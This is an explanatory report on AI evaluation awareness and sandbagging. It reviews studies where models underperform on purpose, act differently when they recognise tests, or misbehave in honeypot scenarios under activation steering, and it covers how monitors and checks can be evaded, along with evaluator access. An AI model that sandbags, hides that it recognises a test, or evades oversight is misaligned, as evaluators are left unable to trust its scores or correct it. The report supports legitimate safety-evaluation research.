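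The researchers also tried to make the audits more realistic through a process they call critique refinement. Before each step, the auditing model drafts several possible actions. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts, the auditing model revises them, and the copy chooses the one that looks most like real use.

| Model | Win rate for ordinary audits | Win rate after refinement |
|---|---|---|
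| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 almost never wrote that it was being tested, yet it chose the real transcript in 99% of comparisons with ordinary audits. This shows that it could tell the two apart when asked, but not that it did so during the audits. Comparing two complete transcripts is also easier than recognising a test while taking it.

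Refining the audits made models less likely to write that they were being tested, though the effect was less clear for GPT-5.5, which rarely wrote this to begin with. This is useful confirmation that the audits became more realistic, because copies of the same model both guided the refinement and judged the result. The win rate might therefore have risen partly because the audits were tailored to that model's judgements. The refined audits also strayed further from their original instructions, especially for GPT-5.5, so some may no longer have tested what the researchers intended.

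A second technique, which is easier to apply to capability tests, places the model in the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tools match real use. In coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the rates for the other four models stayed at 3% or less. An evaluator could set a programming or security challenge in the same software without changing the task, but a multiple-choice exam would still look like an exam.

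Realism tests share some weaknesses with probes. A model may distinguish the transcripts by length or topic instead of by signs of testing, and Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that length might explain some of the low win rates in a further experiment with longer audits. The measure also relies on honest answers, so a model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately choosing the wrong transcript. Results can also become outdated, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found newer models are better at noticing artificial data and inconsistent tool responses.

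## Suppressing evaluation awareness and repeating the test

An evaluator can check whether recognising a test lowered a model's score by using activation steering to suppress that recognition and then repeating the same questions. If the score rises, the first score was probably too low.

### The procedure

The evaluator first needs a direction v for evaluation awareness. This is usually the difference between a model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. In one of Anthropic's pairs, the first prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as having a conversation with a user. The evaluator then runs the evaluation while subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations.

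The push must be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that the model writes nonsense. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic set the strength at 0.1 times the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the strongest push that kept garbled output negligible.

Finally, the evaluator compares the steered score with the unsteered score and with scores from runs that used random vectors of equal size. The random vectors are necessary because almost any disturbance can alter a model's behaviour, and noise alone can raise the score of a model that is withholding answers. If random vectors produce the same gain as steering, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of awareness.

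### How much a random vector controls for

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that outperforming random vectors is weaker evidence than it may appear. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction. They compared 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B with a steering vector meant to make the model less inclined to agree with the user, and about 90% of the cosines lay between −0.022 and 0.024. Random vectors therefore test whether an arbitrary direction has the same effect, but not whether a vector for a related concept would.

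Two vectors of equal size can also disturb a model by very different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the vectors so that each changed the model's word probabilities on neutral text by about the same amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

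They also built a stricter control from the same prompt pairs as the real vector, randomly swapping which prompt in each pair they subtracted from the other. None of the 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real vector, but 4 of the 320 swapped vectors did, so the real vector failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. The stricter control has its own weakness, because swapping often left much of the original direction in place. All four of those vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the real one.

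The number of control vectors matters too. With ten random vectors as controls, the real vector would have the largest effect one time in 11 by chance, even if it were no different from the others. Luo and colleagues found that even 100 vectors per control were too few to meet their own standard.

### Model organisms that behave differently in tests

Researchers can test whether steering works on a model they have trained to behave differently during evaluations. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises. Their model adds type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. It also treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards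 deployment reduced its use of type hints during evaluations.

This result shows that steering can change a behaviour that depends on recognising a test. But the organism responds to a trigger that the researchers trained into it, and type hints are a matter of style. Restoring an ability that a model is withholding could be harder.

The researchers used exam questions to test the later organism, which adds a section sign (§) to its reply when it recognises an evaluation. They steered it with a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts, which they added at six layers. At each layer, the added vector was 12% as large as the activation. The table shows how often the sign appeared. In every column, the system prompt also gave the model its fictional identity.

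| Questions | No intervention | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Steering almost eliminated the sign on EvalAwareBench, where it was already rare, but left it on most MMLU and TruthfulQA questions. Many capability tests look like MMLU, so steering may leave much of a model's awareness intact on them. The sign may be partly a learned response to the form of a question, in which case steering could have removed more awareness than these figures suggest. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation worked far better than steering.

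### Withheld answers about hazardous knowledge

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) tested whether steering could recover performance that a model was withholding, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Under a neutral prompt, the model answered 58.6% correctly. A second prompt told it that it was being evaluated for dangerous knowledge, that too much competence would lead to its shutdown, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. Its accuracy fell to 15.6%.

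The researchers first looked for directions related to testing. They trained six sets of probes on different data and kept the best layer for each. They chose a probe trained on 203 direct questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, because it worked best across other datasets. Its AUROC on a set of test and deployment prompts was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The probe also classified 94% of the prompts in an existing sandbagging dataset as tests.

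They then steered the model along the probe directions and, separately, along 15 sparse autoencoder features. Five of the features related to deception or testing, five to expertise and following instructions, and five to unrelated subjects such as pirates and glass. For comparison, they added three short sentences to the user's message, telling the model that it was now in deployment, was not in an evaluation and did not need to worry about being shut down. The table converts the recovery rates they report into approximate accuracies.

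| Intervention | Share of the gap recovered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% |
| Probe directions | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25% |
| Best of the 15 features | 25% | 26% |
| Added text about deployment | 83% | 51% |

Steering with the emoticon feature, which has no apparent connection with the task, brought the model's accuracy to almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing, and the best feature brought it barely higher. Steering may therefore have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers without making it choose them. Nguyen and colleagues found that features related to testing, deception and multiple-choice answering usually did better than the rest, but they suspect that steering may only have added "more targeted noise".

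The researchers suggest that steering along the probe directions failed because the model was not using its representation of evaluation to sandbag. This is plausible, because the prompt directly told the model to answer incorrectly, and that instruction remained in its context during steering. The added text may have worked by contradicting the reason for the instruction. The steering may also have been too weak, as the researchers only tried strengths up to 1.0 on normalised vectors.

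A preliminary 2026 experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, examined the same link more closely. The researcher gave the model each question in exam style and in natural style, with wording that suggested either a test or deployment. This allowed the researcher to find a direction that distinguished test from deployment wording regardless of the question's format. It did so with an AUROC of about 0.81, even for wording not in the training data.

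Steering along this direction did not change how much the model sandbagged. Going from the strongest steering one way to the strongest the other way changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points on 300 questions, no more than would be expected from the results for 24 random directions. At a later layer, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but this was the opposite of the expected effect, and random vectors did the same. The direction also could not predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, with AUROCs close to 0.5. It seemed to track the description of the test rather than the underperformance.

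This model was also sandbagging because of a prompt, so the result does not rule out a causal link in a model that decides for itself to hold back when it recognises a test. The steering was very gentle too, changing the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of about 0.001, whereas Luo and colleagues set theirs at about 0.1. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough that stronger steering might give a different result.

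### Conduct tests on Claude models

Anthropic has used steering on models that were not deliberately trained to behave differently when they recognise a test. Most of these experiments concern conduct rather than capability, but they show how steering affects a frontier model and how its effects compare with those of control vectors.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
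| Awareness vectors | Prompt pairs and SAE features | Prompt pairs and SAE features | Prompt pairs |
| Strength | Adjusted for each experiment | 0.25, at the middle layer | 0.1, at all layers |
| Controls | Random SAE features | Random SAE features | Pairs of unrelated sentences |
| Effect on misconduct in audits | Increase with several vectors | Modest increase | Moderate increase with one vector |
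| Capability test | None | LAB-Bench | LAB-Bench |

In September 2025, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 honeypot scenarios that it also used to study awareness features. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the awareness vectors reduced these mentions, and subtracting some of them led the model to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misbehaviour. The earlier Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

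The effect depended on the test. In a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few of 50 runs). In a set about financial crime, it stayed at zero.

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5, the random features also increased misbehaviour in its automated audits, though by less than the awareness vectors did. Anthropic concluded that part of the effect probably came from the act of steering, which puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. In tests of deception and flattery, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness vectors did.

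For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its control vectors from pairs of sentences with no relevant meaning, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. These are better controls than random features in one respect, because Anthropic made them the same way as the awareness vectors. Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect in the audits. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by complying with harmful instructions and requests.

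### A biology test repeated under steering

The experiment on Opus 4.6 most relevant to capability evaluations used two tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge. One tests understanding of laboratory protocols, and the other tests planning the steps of molecular cloning, the copying of DNA fragments. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately getting questions wrong because it recognised a test or considered the subject dangerous.

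Anthropic had already looked for sandbagging without using the model's internals. Another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also compared scores from different stages of training, because a model that learned to hold back might score lower on a task it could once do.

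Eight of about 200 tasks showed such a decline. Anthropic attributed three of the declines to refusals and one to a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. Two others occurred on tasks that models could easily cheat on and that even the worst version did well on. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the remaining two, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. It acknowledged that both checks could miss subtle sandbagging if the model did not write about it.

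Steering could detect some of what those checks would miss, because it does not depend on the model writing down its intentions. Anthropic ran the two LAB-Bench tasks while subtracting each of the awareness vectors. It also subtracted two refusal vectors, because doing so might reveal knowledge that the model was withholding when a question seemed dangerous. None of the vectors had a significant effect on accuracy, and the scores stayed close to those of the control run. The earlier experiment on Opus 4.5 had the same result on both tasks.

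Anthropic describes the result as "no evidence of sandbagging", which is more cautious than saying the model was not sandbagging. If Opus 4.6 had been withholding a large amount of biology knowledge because it was aware of being tested, suppressing that awareness should have raised its scores. The result is therefore evidence against this explanation for a low score, but only to the extent that the vectors suppressed the model's awareness on these questions.

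Anthropic did not report repeating the LAB-Bench experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that it knew to be underperforming. Nguyen and colleagues' work on Llama shows why that would help. They knew that their model was withholding 43 percentage points, yet steering along the probe directions recovered almost none of that gap. If they had not known about the sandbagging, they might have mistaken this result for evidence that the score reflected the model's full ability.

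Finding no significant effect also doesn't rule out a moderate one. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 questions, both with and without steering. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the two runs were independent, an evaluator could confidently rule out chance only if the scores differed by at least about 11 points. Comparing the model's answers from the two runs question by question would detect smaller changes.

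Anthropic's safety policy did not require LAB-Bench before release. The steering experiments also left out the two tasks whose decline remained unexplained. Repeating those tasks with steering would have tested a more specific suspicion.

### Awareness that remained after steering

Anthropic also investigated how much of Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness remained after steering. It used a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail, partly because this scenario is contrived and easy to recognise as a test. Researchers subtracted the vector contrasting testing with conversation, took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and gave the activations at those tokens to an activation oracle. Another Claude model read the oracle's descriptions and judged whether they mentioned awareness of being evaluated. A transcript counted as showing unverbalised awareness if at least one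 of the 50 descriptions mentioned it.

Steering substantially reduced the rate from a very high level, but it remained fairly high even though the model had almost stopped writing about being tested. An evaluator who checked only what the model wrote would therefore have concluded that steering had removed nearly all of the model's awareness of being tested.

This rule inflates the absolute rates, as counting whole conversations did for Mythos Preview. It can also make a large improvement look small. If reports at different tokens were independent and steering reduced the share of tokens with a report from 5% to 2%, the share of transcripts with a report would fall only from 92% to 64%. Also reporting the share of tokens would help distinguish weak, scattered readings from persistent awareness.

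The reduction may also be partly an artefact of steering, which subtracts a testing direction from the same activations that an oracle reads. The oracle could therefore report less awareness even if the model's later computation still treated the scenario as a test. An evaluator could check this by applying the oracle to activations from before the subtraction, although this is difficult when steering affects every layer. Text inversion could cause the opposite error, making the oracle overreport awareness because the scenario is easy to recognise as a test.

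Anthropic did not make this estimate on LAB-Bench. Opus 4.6 may have been less aware of being tested there, because biology questions contain no suspicious story, or more aware, because they look like an exam. The organism with the section sign suggests that exam questions may be especially resistant to steering, but it is a different and much smaller model.

### What a steered score means

Suppose a model scores 50% on a multiple-choice test without steering. The table gives possible results, using invented numbers and assuming enough questions to rule out chance.

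| Score with the awareness vector | Average score with control vectors | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 49% | Something that the awareness vector suppresses had lowered the score |
| 62% | 61% | Disturbing the model raises its score, whatever the vector means |
| 50% | 50% | Awareness does not lower the score, or steering did not suppress it |
| 50% | 42% | Recovered performance may be hiding damage from steering |
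| 42% | 42% | Steering damaged the model |
| 38% | 49% | The awareness vector removed something that the task needs |

A higher score is the most useful result for estimating a capability. If the model answers 62% of the questions correctly when guessing would give 25%, it is probably capable of scoring at least 62%, even if control vectors raise the score just as much. The controls help explain why the model originally scored lower. As with noise injection, an evaluator who tries many settings should confirm the best result on new questions.

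If the score does not change, the evaluator needs to know whether the method could have detected sandbagging. One check is to modify a copy of the model so that it underperforms only when it recognises a test, then see whether the same vector restores its score. If it does, the original model's unchanged score is stronger evidence that it was not sandbagging, although a model that had learned to sandbag by itself might use a different mechanism. If the vector fails on the copy, the unchanged score is very weak evidence.

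A lower score with steering does not show that the unsteered score was too high, because steering can make a model less competent, and the original run still shows what it can do. The model might also try less hard when it does not expect to be graded. Its everyday performance would then be lower than its test score, but a developer worried about dangerous capabilities would still need the higher figure.

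Evaluators can estimate the damage by steering the model on harmless questions of similar difficulty, on which it has no obvious reason to hold back. If steering lowers the harmless score from 80% to 72% but leaves the hazardous score at 50%, the adjusted gain on the hazardous questions is

(50 − 50) − (72 − 80) = 8 percentage points.

This suggests that steering recovered about 8 points but also reduced general competence by about 8 points. The calculation assumes that steering damages performance equally on both sets and that the model answers the harmless questions honestly. A model that sandbags on every test would violate the second assumption. Steering would then also recover performance on the harmless questions, which would make the damage look smaller than it is.

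How evaluators treat garbled answers can also change the result. In its experiments on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic excluded transcripts that a classifier had marked as nonsensical. That is reasonable when measuring how often a model misbehaves, but on a capability test it would remove failures caused by the steering and raise the score. Reporting the score with and without those transcripts would avoid the problem.

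### Lost caution and lost competence

Subtracting the evaluation-awareness vector may also weaken a model's representations of danger, ethics or formality, because the activations for a prompt about testing may contain information about those too. Anthropic gives the example of a vector that is the average of one direction for evaluation awareness and another for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would make a model both less aware of tests and less ethical, even if neither property normally affected the other. Anthropic considers this less likely because its prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out.

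Awareness and caution might also be connected in the model's ordinary reasoning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 cooperated more with misuse under steering, and suggested that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If the model also wonders this with real users, the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

This objection is more serious for tests of conduct than for tests of capability. An evaluator measuring hazardous biology knowledge wants to know what the model could do without its caution, which is why Anthropic also subtracted the refusal vectors. If steering removes caution and the score rises, the model had the knowledge. But the evaluator could not conclude that the model had been sandbagging because it recognised a test, since it might have been avoiding a dangerous subject, as its developer intended.

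A loss of competence is a greater problem for capability tests, and it can be hard to notice. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test, to delete files that would incriminate it. Under steering, it completed its routine tasks and deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. This may mean that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the original refusal. But Anthropic also suggests that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning or made it take whatever actions were available. The same loss of reflection would lower the model's score on a difficult science problem.

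*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes earlier findings that steering can make text less coherent, improve a targeted behaviour while reducing capability, and have different effects on different prompts. Short multiple-choice answers may hide such damage because the model needs to produce only one letter. In a long security challenge, a small increase in the error rate at each step could prevent the model from finishing, even if steering had also removed a reason to hold back.

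Telling the model it is in deployment avoids this kind of damage, and it recovered far more of Llama's withheld performance than steering did. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a more capable model might ignore such a message or take it as further evidence of a test. Steering does not require the model to believe the message, so it could still be useful where the message fails. However, no experiment described here has shown that steering against evaluation awareness can recover withheld performance that a prompt could not.

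## The access that evaluators need

Anthropic could steer Claude Opus 4.6 because it built the model and runs it on its own systems. To repeat the biology test under steering, an outside evaluator would need permission to alter the model's activations. Developers have usually let outsiders do little more than send prompts and read replies, which rules out most of the methods in the earlier sections.

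### What each method requires

The table lists the minimum access an evaluator needs to use each method. The costs either were reported by researchers or follow from the procedure. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some point in training.

| Method | Minimum access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the order of options or the wording of questions | Text output | One more run of the test for each order or wording |
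| Comparing the probabilities of a confession and a denial | Token probabilities | Two readings per conversation |
| Linear probe | Activations | From 16 pairs of prompts to 163,016 transcripts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, and an autoencoder for that model | Little, if the developer already has an autoencoder |
| Steering, grafting or switching off attention heads | Permission to alter activations | Two to five pairs of examples for a graft, plus runs with control vectors |
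| Noise injection | Permission to alter weights or activations | One run of the test for each noise level and random seed |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Fine-tuning | From one solved example to several hundred |
| Activation oracle | Activations, and fine-tuning of a copy of the model | About 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Finding prompts on which a suspect and a reference model disagree | The suspect's activations, and a clean reference model to fine-tune | About 10,000 training prompts |
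| Comparing scores from different stages of training | Earlier checkpoints | One run of the test for each checkpoint |

None of these methods requires the evaluator to have a copy of the weights. Even for noise injection, the developer's software could add the random numbers and return only the model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model but not copy its weights. In the paper's comparison of audit techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

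An evaluator can send training examples to the developer's system and then question the fine-tuned model, all without seeing its internals. Casper and colleagues still class fine-tuning as white-box access, while some later work classes it as "grey-box", meaning limited access to a model's internals. An agreement that promises white-box or grey-box access therefore needs to list the operations it permits.

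Staff time can matter as much as computing power. The auditors in the AI Security Institute's blind test had an average of 48 person-hours for each model and still ran out of time.

### What outputs alone can show

Some models leave a trace of sandbagging in the answers they choose. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models 2,000 exam questions, each with ten options lettered A to J. The models answered once normally and once after being told to sandbag. Cacioli then rotated the options of every question by a random number of places, so that each option had the same neighbours but a different letter, and repeated both runs.

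The test measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the letters, using the normalised entropy

H = −(Σ p_i ln p_i) / ln 10,

where p_i is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that chose E half the time and spread the rest evenly would have an entropy of about 0.78.

When Llama-3-8B was sandbagging, its entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, even though the option at E had changed every time. The model scored 72.1% when the rotation put the right answer at E and 4.3% when the right answer was at A. A model that picked E half the time regardless of content would have scored only about 50% when E was right, so the content of the options still had some influence.

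The other two models largely did not follow the instruction to sandbag, and their entropy stayed above 0.97, so the positive result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model given an explicit instruction. That model chose the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance. The evidence for a preferred position comes from the overall distribution of answers, which hardly changed.

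Honest models might also fail this test, because other kinds of pressure could push a model towards one letter, and nobody knows how often that would happen. A model that identifies the right answer and avoids it in varied ways would pass. A sandbagger like Cedar might also copy the weaker model's spread of letters. Cacioli expects the test to become less useful as models become more sophisticated.

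An older test comes from forensic psychology, where a person who feigns memory loss may score below chance on questions with fixed options. Cacioli looked for this in the same three models in a pilot study, and none of the 12 results was significantly below chance.

Evaluators can also ask each question in several wordings. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question in eight wordings out of ten. If it were guessing independently each time, it would do this well only about four times in 10,000, so it probably knows the answer. Failure under every wording is less informative, because a model that does not know the answer and one that consistently sandbags would both fail every time. Mixed results do not prove sandbagging, since the benign models in the blind test also responded differently to different prompts.

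Token probabilities reduce the number of attempts such tests need. If a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right letter, an evaluator who sees only text needs about 84 attempts to estimate that chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The probabilities give it in one attempt, as long as the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Probabilities can also replace activations in some tests, such as the comparison of confessions and denials in *Telling FIBS*.

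### The argument for deeper access

As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, writing that month, argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of trying. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An evaluator who sees only the final output cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

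With access to a model's internals, evaluators can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to reveal dormant capabilities. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

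*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the merits of black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests carry fewer security risks, work on any kind of system, and measure behaviour that the system would show in use. Measuring that behaviour is a strong advantage when an auditor wants to know how a product treats its users. It helps less with withheld capabilities, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do under conditions that the test may not have reproduced.

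Experiments since 2024 support Casper and colleagues most clearly on fine-tuning, which restored performance in the blind test when prompts had not. The evidence for reading and steering activations is more mixed, because adding a few words to the text sometimes recovered at least as much withheld performance as altering the model's internals. An evaluator with limited bargaining power would therefore do well to ask for fine-tuning access before access to activations.

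Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, replies and chain of thought; checkpoints; versions without refusal training; safety filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
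| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Deployment settings, detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with significant gains in capability. AL3 might suit a model with a very large gain, particularly if the decision to deploy it depends on the evaluation.

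Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. It would let an evaluator train a suspect model on solved examples, but not probe or steer it. Information such as the system prompt also matters, since an evaluator who sees it can tell whether a model failed a dangerous question because it was told to avoid the subject.

More of one kind of access cannot fully make up for a lack of another. White-box methods take longer to set up than prompts, so an evaluator who has access to activations but only a week to use them might learn little. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

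### Giving access while keeping the weights

A developer can let evaluators work in its offices on its own machines. It can give them temporary accounts, record what they do and prevent them from taking files away. The evaluators can run many kinds of experiment and correct mistakes as they go. But they have to trust that the model on the machine is the one the developer will release, and that the developer has not left out relevant checkpoints or documents. They can partly check the model's identity by saving its answers to a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with the released model's answers.

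Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer a remote interface that returns activations or accepts steering vectors. A more restrictive version would accept a probe's direction w and constant b and return only the score w · h + b for each token, where h is the token's activation. If an activation contains 8,000 numbers, each probe would reveal only one number per token. An evaluator could still recover the whole activation by submitting 8,000 probes, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, so the developer would need to limit the number of probes.

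Evaluators who use an interface must trust that the activations it returns come from the right model and layer. If the interface also lets them alter activations, they can test this. They record the last layer's activation at the final token of one prompt, then write it over the corresponding activation for another prompt. The model should give the same next-token probabilities as it did for the first prompt. A different result would show that the interface was not doing what the developer claimed. The developer can also see every question that passes through the interface, so evaluators have to trust the developer not to train the model on their test.

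The most restrictive arrangement is for the developer to run the evaluator's code and send back the results. The evaluator then has to trust that the developer's staff used the right model, left the code unchanged and reported every run. Debugging is slow because each correction has to go through the developer. The evaluator can send the real steering vector unlabelled among random ones, so that the staff who run the code do not know which result matters. This guards against unconscious bias more than against fraud, since a developer could still inspect the vectors or invent the results.

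Sometimes an evaluator receives only a statement from the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator can learn of a serious conflict from such a statement, but has no data to examine.

Cryptography and special hardware might eventually replace some of this trust. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can run the evaluator's code on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had run a particular computation on a particular model without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

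### Theft, trade secrets, cost and skill

Deeper access increases the risks of theft and misuse. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered parts of a model, such as its embedding layer, from the information an interface returned. Even token probabilities can reveal the length of a model's activation vectors, which developers may regard as a trade secret. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack.

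Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents the simplest kind of theft, and limits on queries make them harder to reconstruct. Developers can also grant each evaluator only the access that a particular test needs. Some risk remains, and it has to be compared with the risk of releasing a dangerous model based on a misleading score.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn, and some work with several competing companies. Non-disclosure agreements are one response, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. But secrecy can conflict with publication. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes disputes over information that companies regard as intellectual property and that evaluators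 need to assess a model's risks.

Access also takes up developers' staff time and may delay releases. A model may change during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following a common standard, so that the two sides do not negotiate every term afresh. They believe companies can likely manage the security and staffing problems with methods from other industries, which is plausible but mostly an argument from analogy. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

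Evaluators also need the skill and time to use what they receive. The auditors in the blind test had the weights of every model and still got three of five verdicts wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The team had spent only six days on site, so such problems are a reason to allow more time, though a developer could also cite them as a reason to withhold access.

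### What European rules require

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. The article does not mention activations or steering, so a provider might dispute whether the power extends to them. It also gives no right of access to evaluators the Commission has not appointed.

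The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with outside evaluation in more detail. It calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues set out what they think this means:

- Measure 3.5 requires access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, and to their chains of thought, for outside monitoring after release.
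- Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation. Signatories may offer activations or custom fine-tuning to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and undetected sandbagging.
- Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to assess how well safety measures work, including under attack.
- Appendix 3.4 requires relevant information, such as training data and past test results, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

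The Code allows a company to meet the "appropriate" standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a signatory must provide at least black-box access before release, while white-box access goes beyond the current state of the art. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. If developers regularly offered white-box access, the state of the art would change, and the Code might then require more of every signatory.

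### From prompts to embedded evaluators

Before 2026, outside evaluators worked mostly with prompts and replies, and sometimes with chains of thought. But Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with technical details.

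In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report. METR stands by its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) but asks for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

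The Hugging Face attack added to the pressure for access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose long before release. It lists evaluation awareness among their other weaknesses. In September, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

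Anthropic has set up three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the top tier, including METR, have access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

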